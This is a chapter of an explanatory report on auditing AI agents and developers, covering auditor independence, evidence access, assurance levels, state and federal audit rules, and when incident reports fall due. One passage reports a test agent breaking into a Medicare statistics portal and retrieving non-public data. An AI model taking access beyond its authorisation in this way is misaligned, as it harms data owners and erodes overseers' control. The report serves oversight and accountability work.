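Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order under which developers may voluntarily let agencies examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence.

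Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues against giving a government body the power to license AI models. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he writes that the risks are too varied for a single agency and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on it. He wants private organisations to do much of the verification of safety claims. The troubles of the federal centre support his worry about politics, although they also show what happens to an inspector with little money and no legal powers. Private verifiers also face pressure from the companies that pay them.

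### Who should pay

Forbidding fees that depend on the audit's result is sensible, but it leaves most of the pressure to report favorably in place. Suppose an outside firm charges the retailer $24,000 a year, whatever it finds, and expects to keep the contract for five years. If the retailer would drop the firm over an unfavorable report in the first year, reporting honestly would cost the firm $96,000 in future fees.

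Nonprofit auditors feel this pressure too, because AI companies also control their access. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI labs so that the labs will keep working with them (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

There are several alternatives to letting the audited company choose and pay:

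- **A common pool.** Each company contributes, and an administrator assigns auditors and pays them, roughly as in Gujarat. Someone has to run the pool and keep companies from influencing it.
- **Payment by the reader.** An insurer or a large customer hires the auditor. An insurer that will pay for the agent's mistakes wants to know about them, but a customer that depends on a cheap supplier may prefer not to.
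- **Assignment by the state.** The company still pays, but officials decide which auditor it gets. This removes the threat of hiring someone more lenient next year.
- **Inspection of the auditors.** The company chooses and pays, while another body checks the auditor's work and can withdraw its licence. US company accounts work this way, with the PCAOB as the inspector.

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they want disclosure of financial relationships between companies and auditors, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate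 or audit AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they would gain from more auditing, though not obviously from stricter rules for auditors.

Letting the company pay has advantages. The business whose agent creates the risk bears the cost, and the arrangement needs no new law or agency. The retailer can pick a firm that understands payment systems and agree with it on how to protect customers' data. Where audits are voluntary, many companies would not buy one if an outsider chose the auditor. Defenders can also argue that reputation discourages leniency, since a firm known for passing everyone would have nothing useful to sell. But this works only if readers find out which auditors are lenient. In Gujarat they apparently did not, or not soon enough, because false reports remained normal until the researchers changed the system.

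The most promising compromise is for the retailer to pay the fixed $24,000 fee and its insurer to choose the auditor. The insurer could draw the firm at random from a list of five qualified ones and appoint it for three years, and the retailer could dismiss it early only with the insurer's agreement. The Gujarat experiment doesn't prove that this alone would be enough, since its auditors also knew that someone might repeat their measurements.

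A second firm can quickly repeat part of the retailer's audit, but a small repeat check can miss rare errors. If the first auditor reviewed 300 refund decisions, the second firm could decide 30 of them again in two hours. If the first auditor had wrongly passed a tenth of the 300, those 30 repeats would include at least one of the errors about 96% of the time. But if only three decisions were wrong and the auditor hid all three, the repeats would include at least one of them only about 27% of the time. The insurer would do better to place ten decisions it knows to be wrong in the auditor's sample and count how many the auditor reports.

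### What each kind of access can show

An honest and skilled auditor can still reach only the conclusions that the available evidence supports.

| Access | What the auditor can conclude | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as policies, permissions and the code of the $200 rule | The retailer designed a control for each known risk | Whether anybody uses the controls |
| Logs and the payment processor's list | The agent followed the structural rules throughout a period | Whether customers deserved their refunds |
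| Staff, through interviews and observation | How people really work, including the shortcuts they take | How often they take them |
| The live system or a test copy | A control works now, on cases the auditor chose | Whether it worked last month |
| Model internals and training records | Something about why the model behaves as it does, and how the supplier trained it | Whether the retailer's own controls work |

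The sources are most useful together. For example, the log may show that J. Ortiz approved 40 refunds on a Sunday, and an interview may reveal that her colleagues use her login at weekends. The auditor can then count such approvals for the whole year. The auditor should be able to speak to employees without a manager present, since few people would admit to sharing a login in front of the manager who forbade it.

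The auditor should also select the evidence. If the retailer's staff export the refunds, they can leave some out, deliberately or by choosing the wrong filter. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts, for instance, missed most of the agents' activity. The retailer's contract should therefore give the auditor a read-only login to the log, so that the auditor can draw samples without notice.

Few retailers can give an auditor access to the model's internals, because the model's supplier holds them. The refund agent's auditor rarely needs them, since the payment system's ability to block an unapproved $300 refund doesn't depend on how the model works inside. But if the auditor wants to rely on the model's written reasoning, and the supplier claims that it doesn't train models on that reasoning, only training records could confirm the claim. Realistically, one auditor would examine the supplier,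 and the retailer's auditor would use that report after checking that it covers the version of the model that the retailer uses.

Brundage and colleagues list a much wider range of evidence for auditing the companies that build these models, including training processes, how the company divides up its computing power, records of how it makes safety decisions, and interviews with staff. An auditor could use computing records to check, for instance, whether a developer ran a large training project without mentioning it. The amount of access should depend on how much confidence readers want in the result. The paper describes four assurance levels, and at the lower ones the auditor still takes much of what the company says on trust.

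When a company refuses access, the auditor can narrow the conclusion. If the retailer withholds the case files, the auditor can report that employees approved the large refunds before payment, and that without the files it can't judge whether they decided well. It shouldn't accept the retailer's assurances in place of the files. An insurer can then decide whether the narrower conclusion is enough.

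### Protecting secrets during an audit

Companies often have good reasons to keep evidence secret. The retailer's files contain customers' addresses and photographs, and its fraud rules would lose their value if customers learned that it never questions a claim below $60. A developer has more to lose, since a thief could copy its model.

Financial auditors and people who buy companies have long dealt with this problem. Among other methods, Brundage and colleagues recommend letting only some members of the audit team read the most sensitive material, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board and executives can receive the full report, as can regulators in some cases, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

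Newer methods let the auditor learn something about data without reading it. The paper suggests using AI to summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share. A model's summary could mislead METR's investigators, so someone both sides trust should at least compare a random sample of summaries with the originals.

The retailer doesn't need a language model to check structural rules. The auditor can write a program that compares approvals with payments, and the retailer can run it on its own computers and return only the counts. To confirm that the retailer ran the program unaltered and on the complete log, the auditor could compare the program's total with the processor's and ask for 20 refunds chosen from the processor's list. If even one is missing from the output, the retailer would need to explain why.

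The auditor should also keep its sample and test cases secret from the retailer, though the retailer should know every rule it has to follow. If the retailer knew which 300 refunds the auditor would examine, or which test complaints were coming, it could prepare for those and neglect the others. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming.

The retailer can also use confidentiality as an excuse to withhold material from the auditor. A sensible contract requires the retailer to give a written reason each time and names an outside lawyer who can read the material and settle the dispute. California has adopted a milder version for the yearly reports of the organisations it will certify to verify AI. These organisations may remove trade secrets and security details from the reports, but they must describe the kind of information removed and why, and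 keep the full text for five years.

### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California became the first US state to regulate who may audit AI. Neither of its two new laws requires companies to be audited.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors and, from 1 January 2029, bans anyone not on it from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit", according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Such an audit checks the controls around an AI system that are needed to comply with state law. An audit of the retailer's own $200 rule would probably not count, because no state law requires that rule.

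Registered auditors may not examine a company if they have a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. According to Mondaq, they also may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who, within the previous 12 months, was responsible for its subject at the company. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules, and their state board investigates complaints about them. An auditor who breaks the law can lose their registration, and the state can refer the case to the attorney general.

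The rules are stricter for auditors who come from the audited company than for those who want to join it. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for an AI company next year still has a reason to please it, so Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods both before a former employee can audit a company and before an auditor can join one they have audited.

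SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish the criteria for this title and must consider an applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence. An organisation can lose the title for a conflict of interest, a misleading report or a lapse in cybersecurity. It may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This condition rules out the most direct form of financial influence, but an organisation could still go easy on a company for fear of losing it as a client.

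The law also gives these organisations no right to see a company's logs, staff or models, and it doesn't define how much risk is acceptable, though an audit needs both. Companies have only a modest incentive to hire one of these organisations. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. An earlier draft would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. That would have given companies more reason to get certified, but it would also have made a lenient certifier more valuable to them.

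On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom brought both timetables forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than the law does, and to set up the registry by 1 December 2027, 13 months earlier. It also calls for expert advice on four possible changes to state law. One would have all large developers embed verification organisations at their labs for periodic audits. The others concern independent checks of the safety documents that developers must file, a verified "kill switch" for advanced models, and a broader duty to report incidents where a developer loses control of a model.

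The recommendations followed on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists state standards for all AI companies and compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment. The order had suggested letting verification organisations decide which standards were adequate, but under the report's recommendations the state would set the baseline. This would give auditors firmer criteria and give companies less reason to look for the verification organisation with the easiest standards.

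CalMatters reports that the experts would also license auditors and let the state revoke the licences of those without enough independence or expertise. They suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. A proposed surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors would fund public computing, so the companies would presumably still pay for their audits. If lawmakers adopted both ideas, companies would pay auditors chosen by the state. The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law. The governor's announcement doesn't say whether evaluators would work inside the labs.

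### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois has gone further than California on audits. Mondaq's July report describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier AI models, the most capable ones. The retailer's refund agent would not need an audit, though the company that supplies its model might. A yearly audit can examine things that change slowly, such as how a developer decides whether a model is safe to release. It is a poor check on a model that changes every month, unless the auditor also reviews the changes between audits.

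The most prominent federal commitment is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers: controls on the company's models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

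Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord does not establish a common auditor appointed by the government or specify a single method of testing. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the companies will meet to develop standards together. The external auditor assesses whether the controls function as intended, which in financial auditing is a question about operation rather than design. If a company intended to review only 1% of its agents' actions and did so reliably, an auditor could confirm that the control worked without asking whether 1% was enough.

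The signatories agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to the White House statement in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce a process for implementing internal controls, including some to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

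These commitments are easier to check than the accord, because anyone can ask a company in January whether it has hired an auditor and which one. But the auditor may start a month before the company has standards to audit against, and the company will write those standards itself. The statement also doesn't specify how much access the auditor gets, whether anyone outside the company will see the findings, or what happens if a company misses a deadline.

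| Rule | Whom it binds | What it obliges them to do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Register, stay independent, keep reports for ten years | Who chooses the auditor |
| California SB 813 | A state agency, and auditors who want the title | Publish and meet criteria for verification organisations | Access to evidence, and how much risk is acceptable |
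| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Undergo an independent audit every year | How far a yearly verdict holds for a model that keeps changing |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Set up controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | Standards, access, publication and penalties |

More audit requirements may follow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, told MLex (2026) that California's laws are a first step and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". In Congress, a bipartisan House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, combines third-party audits with a three-year block on state laws about AI development. If it passed in that form, a federal audit requirement might replace Illinois's. Whether that made audits stronger would depend on which of the two gave auditors more independence and access.

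## Reporting findings, acting on them and auditing again

After testing the refund agent, the auditor has to write for readers who didn't watch the tests. The retailer needs to know what to fix, and its insurer needs to know how far to rely on the agent in the meantime.

### What belongs in the report

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning behind them, and recommended fixes. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the main steps. For an agent, the report should also give the exact wording of each criterion, the period and configuration tested, the evidence used and the number of deviations. An insurer who reads only that "refund controls were effective" can't tell whether that conclusion covers the 38,000 smaller refunds that nobody approves.

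The statement of scope should list what the auditor left out and why. It should distinguish a lack of time from the retailer's refusal to hand over the case files. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to treat the refusal as a sign that the missing evidence would have been unfavourable, which is known as drawing an adverse inference.

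They also recommend fixing the questions, measures and pass marks before the results are known. Suppose the retailer passes its quarterly review if at most three of 400 decisions are wrong, and the auditor finds four. Without a written definition of "wrong", the retailer will probably argue that one of the four was a borderline case. The retailer should still see a draft and be able to correct factual errors, such as an approval that the auditor overlooked. The auditor then keeps the retailer's objections and the replies on file, so a later reader can see what changed between the draft and the final report.

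### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors in other fields usually offer one of the two levels of assurance defined in ISAE 3000. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the retailer complied with the rule in all material respects." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and states the conclusion negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the retailer did not comply."

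The two sentences imply different amounts of checking, though a hurried reader may take them to mean the same thing. For the first, the auditor would probably match all 2,000 refunds to their approvals, check the log against the payment processor's list and try to get an unapproved payment through. For the second, the auditor might only have interviewed the staff, read the code and matched 60 refunds to their approvals.

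The phrase "in all material respects" limits the conclusion to material deviations, which are those that could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the people who use the report. Suppose the retailer and its insurer agree beforehand that unapproved refunds are material if they exceed 0.5% of the $700,000 paid each month in large refunds, which is $3,500. In March, nine large refunds had no approval. At the average of $350, they total $3,150, which is below the threshold. Three more had an approval without a recorded time, and including them raises the total to $4,200, which is above it. The auditor should report both totals and say which one the conclusion uses.

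A deviation can be material because of its cause, however small the amount. If the nine refunds went through because somebody had switched off the payment check, the agent could have paid out far more while it was off. An insurer would want to know the check was off even if only one refund had gone through.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI developers. Each level gives the auditor more access than the one below.

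| Level | Access and length | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to one system from outside and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
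| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the insides of systems, decision records and staff in several departments, for months | Negligence; favourable test results that the company picked out; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and authority to examine anything, over several years | Most concealment; large training projects that the company did not disclose | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
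| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification by several independent teams, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training projects | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when they wrote. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain and acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. A developer that advertises an "AAL-1 audit" may therefore be using the term for work that an accountant would not call an audit.

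Even the cheapest level costs more than 12 times the $24,000 that the retailer would pay an outside firm to audit the refund agent, but the retailer can still adopt the fourth column of the table for free. A sentence such as "This audit would not have detected an employee approving refunds under a colleague's login" is more useful to an insurer than the word "moderate".

### A sample finding

A finding is easier to act on if it specifies who must do what by when, and what happens if they don't. The auditor could write up the nine unapproved refunds from March like this.

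| Part | Text of the finding |
|---|---|
| Scope | Refunds above $200 that the refund agent paid from 1 to 31 March 2026. The auditor did not examine smaller refunds, or whether customers were owed the money. |
| Criterion | A named employee approved each refund, for that amount, before payment. |
| Evidence | All 2,000 large refunds on the payment processor's list, matched to the approval log; interviews with two administrators |
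| Deviations | Nine refunds ($3,150) without approval. Three more ($1,050) are undecidable because the approval time is blank. |
| Cause | On 24 March the approval system failed. An administrator switched the payment check off for 45 minutes and recorded no exception. |
| Conclusion | Reasonable assurance that the retailer complied in March, except for these 12 refunds. The exception is material because of its cause. |
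| Owner | R. Patel, head of payment systems |
| Repair and deadline | By 15 May 2026, nobody can switch the check off without a second person's consent and an automatic end time, and the system rejects approvals without a time. |
| Retest | Internal audit disconnects the approval system in the test copy and requests ten refunds of $300. All ten must stop. |
| Suspension | The agent's permission to pay more than $200 expires on 15 May unless the retest has succeeded. It ends at once if the agent pays another large refund without approval. |

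The suspension takes effect unless somebody confirms the repair, so it doesn't depend on a manager being willing to order it. The retailer can also afford it. If employees took ten minutes to handle each large refund themselves instead of four to approve it, they would need about 200 extra hours a month, or $6,000 at $30 an hour. If the only sanction were to stop all 40,000 refunds, Patel could safely assume that nobody would use it.

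The retailer may have good reasons to reject a recommendation. In that case, someone senior should accept the remaining risk in writing and set a date to review the decision. Otherwise the same finding will reappear every year, and readers will learn to skip it.

### New York City's hiring law

Laws that require audits often don't specify how a finding should lead to a repair. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must get an independent audit every year, publish the results, and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. US authorities often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason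 to investigate discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its own hiring process. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

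Employers also had reasons to stay silent. The highest fine, $1,500 per violation per day, comes to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published report with a poor ratio could help someone bring a costlier discrimination case. Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the rules didn't apply to them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

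The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied on complaints to enforce the law, although a rejected candidate would rarely know that a tool had been involved. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work up to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. When the Comptroller's staff rang the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

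Letting employers decide whether the law applied to them failed, and so did relying on complaints from people who lacked the information to complain. Publication worked better because it let the students count reports and gave the Comptroller something to check the department's reviews against. The retailer's head of customer service should therefore not decide whether her agent is in scope, and someone outside the audit team should occasionally repeat the team's reviews.

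The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It has become more active under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In autumn 2026 the department also warned companies against harmful uses of algorithms. The biggest case that WilmerHale describes, a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay rather than hiring software, but it includes a platform on which workers send details of their trips directly to the department. A similar platform for job applicants would reduce the department's dependence on what employers choose to publish. Hiring more inspectors would not fix the definition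 that lets employers decide whether they are in scope.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011, Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The resulting order required an independent professional to assess the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the programme for February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that its controls provided reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. During those two years, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Newspapers revealed the full scale in March 2018, and Facebook later estimated that the data concerned up to 87 million people.

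Unlike Local Law 144, the order had a clear scope, a fixed schedule and a regulator that could impose heavy penalties. But its evidence was weak, because the assessor examined controls that Facebook had designed and described, and could rely heavily on what Facebook's managers asserted. When the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, it also changed these rules. The assessor must now gather facts, sample and test independently, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC can also approve or remove the assessor. Facebook paid the fine, but the fine followed from reporting by journalists, not from an assessment.

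### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion must be positive, positive with comments or negative. With either of the last two, the auditor adds recommendations, and the platform has one month to report how it will carry them out. The platform must justify rejecting any recommendation and describe any alternative measures. It must publish the audit report and its response, except for confidential material, within three months of receiving the report.

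This follow-up rule is the part most worth copying. A platform can still reject a recommendation, but it must publicly give a reason that next year's auditor can check. The retailer could also give its managers a month to respond to each finding, and share their responses with the board and the insurer.

The audit criteria are less convincing. Platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to children, but the auditor has to decide what would have been enough. Two competent firms could therefore reach different opinions on the same platform, and the platform chooses which firm to hire.

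The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching the Act. Its first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation it opened in December 2023. The first audit reports appeared in late 2024, after that investigation began, so the fine isn't evidence that the audits work. A better test would be whether platforms carry out the recommendations they accept, and whether the problems then become rarer.

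### Why companies under-report their own failures

Many frameworks rely on organisations to disclose their own weaknesses. US public companies have had to do this for their financial controls since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examined companies that later restated their accounts because of errors they traced to weak controls. Only about a third had reported those weaknesses while the accounts were wrong, and the share fell over time. Larger companies, companies that needed to raise outside capital and clients of large audit firms were less likely to report them.

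The study can't measure what share of all control weaknesses companies disclose, because it leaves out companies that reported a weakness and repaired it in time to avoid restating their accounts. Some companies that did restate may have discovered the weakness only when they found the error. Even so, a clean report from management was clearly weak evidence of sound controls.

Companies may also have had little to gain from reporting control weaknesses. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, found that lawsuits and changes of management and auditor were more common after a restatement if the company had previously reported the weakness. This may be because a company that has admitted a weakness finds it harder to claim later that it didn't know.

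The retailer can reverse this incentive internally. A manager who reports a switched-off check within a day could have until the normal deadline to repair it. If the auditor finds the same fault first, the agent could immediately lose its permission to pay large refunds. This also helps with the problem Coglianese and Lazer identified, that a duty to fix whatever one finds discourages looking.

### When a reporting deadline starts

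Organisations have to report some findings to people outside the organisation, usually by a deadline. An incident in Australia illustrates how much depends on when the reporting period starts. In June 2026, OpenAI was internally testing an agent whose task was to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patients' records.

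Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Agency staff first saw the email on the afternoon of the 11th and confirmed the vulnerability on the 15th.

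Suppose a law had required notice within 72 hours. Whether OpenAI complied would depend on the event that started the clock.

| The 72 hours start when | Date | Notice due | The email of 10 September was |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 22 June | 80 days late |
| OpenAI documents the incident | 12 August at the latest | 15 August at the latest | At least 26 days late |
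| OpenAI considers the facts established | Whenever OpenAI decides | Three days later | Possibly on time |
| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 18 September | Eight days early |

The third row is close to OpenAI's own explanation. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". A company has no deadline if it can investigate for as long as it likes before the notice period starts, though a hasty notice may be wrong and cause needless alarm. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed the affected parties much sooner and had learned to give notice "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

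The first row would be unfair in a different way, because the deadline would have passed before anyone at OpenAI knew about the incident. The second row is the best of the four, with a small change. The clock should start when anyone who works for the company first records a reasonable suspicion, even if no manager has confirmed it. The company can then send a short first notice and correct it later.

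A reporting deadline that starts when a company suspects an incident still favours companies that don't look for incidents. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, and OpenAI found the incident only because it searched its old runs. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on such reviews. A reporting rule should therefore include a duty to search, and the report should give the dates of the event and its discovery, with a time zone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States.

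The rule also has to define what counts as meeting the deadline. A notice should count only once it has gone to an agreed contact and somebody has acknowledged it. OpenAI emailed its notice of the incident to an address for security tips from the public, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard of the incident nine days after the email. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI has said that it would welcome this.

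Suppose an employee notices on a Monday that the refund agent sent one customer's bank details to another. Her manager confirms it on Thursday, and the legal department agrees the following Tuesday that it counts as an incident. If the insurer's policy requires notice within three days of "an incident", the retailer will be tempted to count from that Tuesday. The policy should specify that the three days start when an employee first notices the problem, which here is the Monday.

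### When an audit conclusion expires

A report on an agent can go out of date even if nobody made a mistake. Local Law 144 addresses this by requiring that a tool have had a bias audit within one year of its use, as DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* summarises it. A yearly limit is easy to check, but a tool that changes a month after its audit could go another 11 months without a new audit.

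Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit conclusion should state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse automatically when one of them changes materially. Similarly, an aviation company must apply to amend its approval if it changes so that it no longer meets the requirements. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to check more often the things that change faster. An auditor might examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor settings and behaviour continuously.

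For the refund agent, five kinds of event should end at least part of the conclusion.

| Event | What the auditor can no longer conclude | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or version | That the agent judges claims correctly and attempts few forbidden payments | A fixed set of old complaints, including refusals |
| A new tool | That the agent can move money only through the payment system | What the tool can do, including side effects its description omits |
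| A new permission or limit | That the agent belongs in its risk tier | The tier, and payments just below and above the new limit |
| A changed instruction | That the agent applies the written grounds as before | The same fixed set, plus complaints that the new wording concerns |
| An incident | That the control which failed works, and that the later checks would have caught the failure | Each of those controls, after the repair |

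The conclusion about the payment system's $200 check still holds when the agent's model changes, as long as the check and the agent's permissions stay the same. Reusing conclusions like this one avoids a full audit after every change. If the retailer edited the agent's instructions eight times a month and ran a full 120-hour audit each time, the audits would take 960 hours a month.

Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on this for AI, whereas financial auditors have established thresholds. The length of an edit is a poor guide, as the sentence about a fine in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment showed. Measuring the edit's effect is safer. The retailer could keep 300 old complaints and run them through the agent after every change. It first runs the unchanged agent twice to see how much the answers vary by chance. Suppose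 six decisions differ. If the new version then differs from the old one in seven, there is little sign of a change, although someone should read those seven in case they include a new and serious kind of error. If it differs in 25, the conclusion about the agent's judgement lapses until the auditor has investigated.

Model suppliers sometimes change a model without announcing it, so the retailer should also run some of the complaints on a schedule. A nightly run of 20 would include at least one affected complaint 88% of the time if the change affected 10% of complaints, but only 18% of the time if it affected 1%. Running all 300 once a week would raise that 18% to 95%, though chance variation could still hide a small effect.

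Other events can matter even when the software stays the same. The retailer might replace the approving employee or double her caseload, or the law might change. In October 2026, New York City proposed rules for automated customer service that would require companies to keep logs of every covered interaction for three years, according to WilmerHale. If the city adopts them and the refund agent serves customers there, the 15 months that the retailer plans to keep its protected log could be too short.

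The retailer should publish the audit's status where the insurer can look it up, with the number of the configuration it applies to and an end date no more than a year away. A PDF certificate would still look valid after the agent had changed.

### Measuring the framework itself

This work produces many figures, most of which describe activity. Hui Chen, who had advised the US Department of Justice on corporate compliance, and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School criticise such figures in *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018). Many companies count how many employees completed a training course, but this doesn't show whether anyone learned something or behaved differently. Chen and Soltes want companies to tie each measure to one of the programme's goals, such as preventing or detecting misconduct. They also warn that self-reported data can be biased. The retailer would therefore learn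 little by asking its approvers how carefully they read each request.

Five measures better indicate whether the framework finds and repairs real faults. Each can also improve while the framework gets worse, especially if someone's bonus depends on that measure.

| Measure | How someone could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rules that the records can decide | Delete the difficult rules, or split easy ones into several | Weight each rule by the money or harm it covers, and list the undecidable ones |
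| Share of seeded violations caught | Plant obvious cases, or warn the reviewers | Use real past faults, and report easy and hard cases separately |
| Time to repair a finding | Record it late, or close it before the repair works | Count from the first record of the fault to a successful retest |
| Number of rules that nobody failed all year | Record trivial failures to make a rule look active | Plant a serious violation of each such rule and see whether a check catches it |
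| Share of known harm found by other routes, such as customers or the press | Make complaining harder, or relabel complaints as questions | Compare with disputes recorded by banks and insurers |

Suppose the auditor can decide from the records whether 16 of the retailer's 20 rules, or 80%, were followed. If a manager splits four of those 16 into five rules each, the auditor can decide 32 of 36. The figure rises to 89%, but the auditor still can't decide the same four rules.

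Average repair time is misleading if it includes only finished repairs. If the retailer fixed three findings in ten days each and the hardest has been open for 200 days, the average for the finished ones is ten days. Including the open one raises the average to at least 57.5 days. The retailer should also report the age of the oldest open finding.

Harm found by other routes is probably the most informative of the five, because it doesn't depend on the auditor having thought of the right test. It would have exposed the weakness of Facebook's assessments. Suppose that in one year the retailer's own checks find 40 cases in which the agent wrongly refused a refund, and customers report 25 such cases. Ten appear on both lists, so the retailer knows of 55 in total, and its checks missed 15 of them, or 27%.

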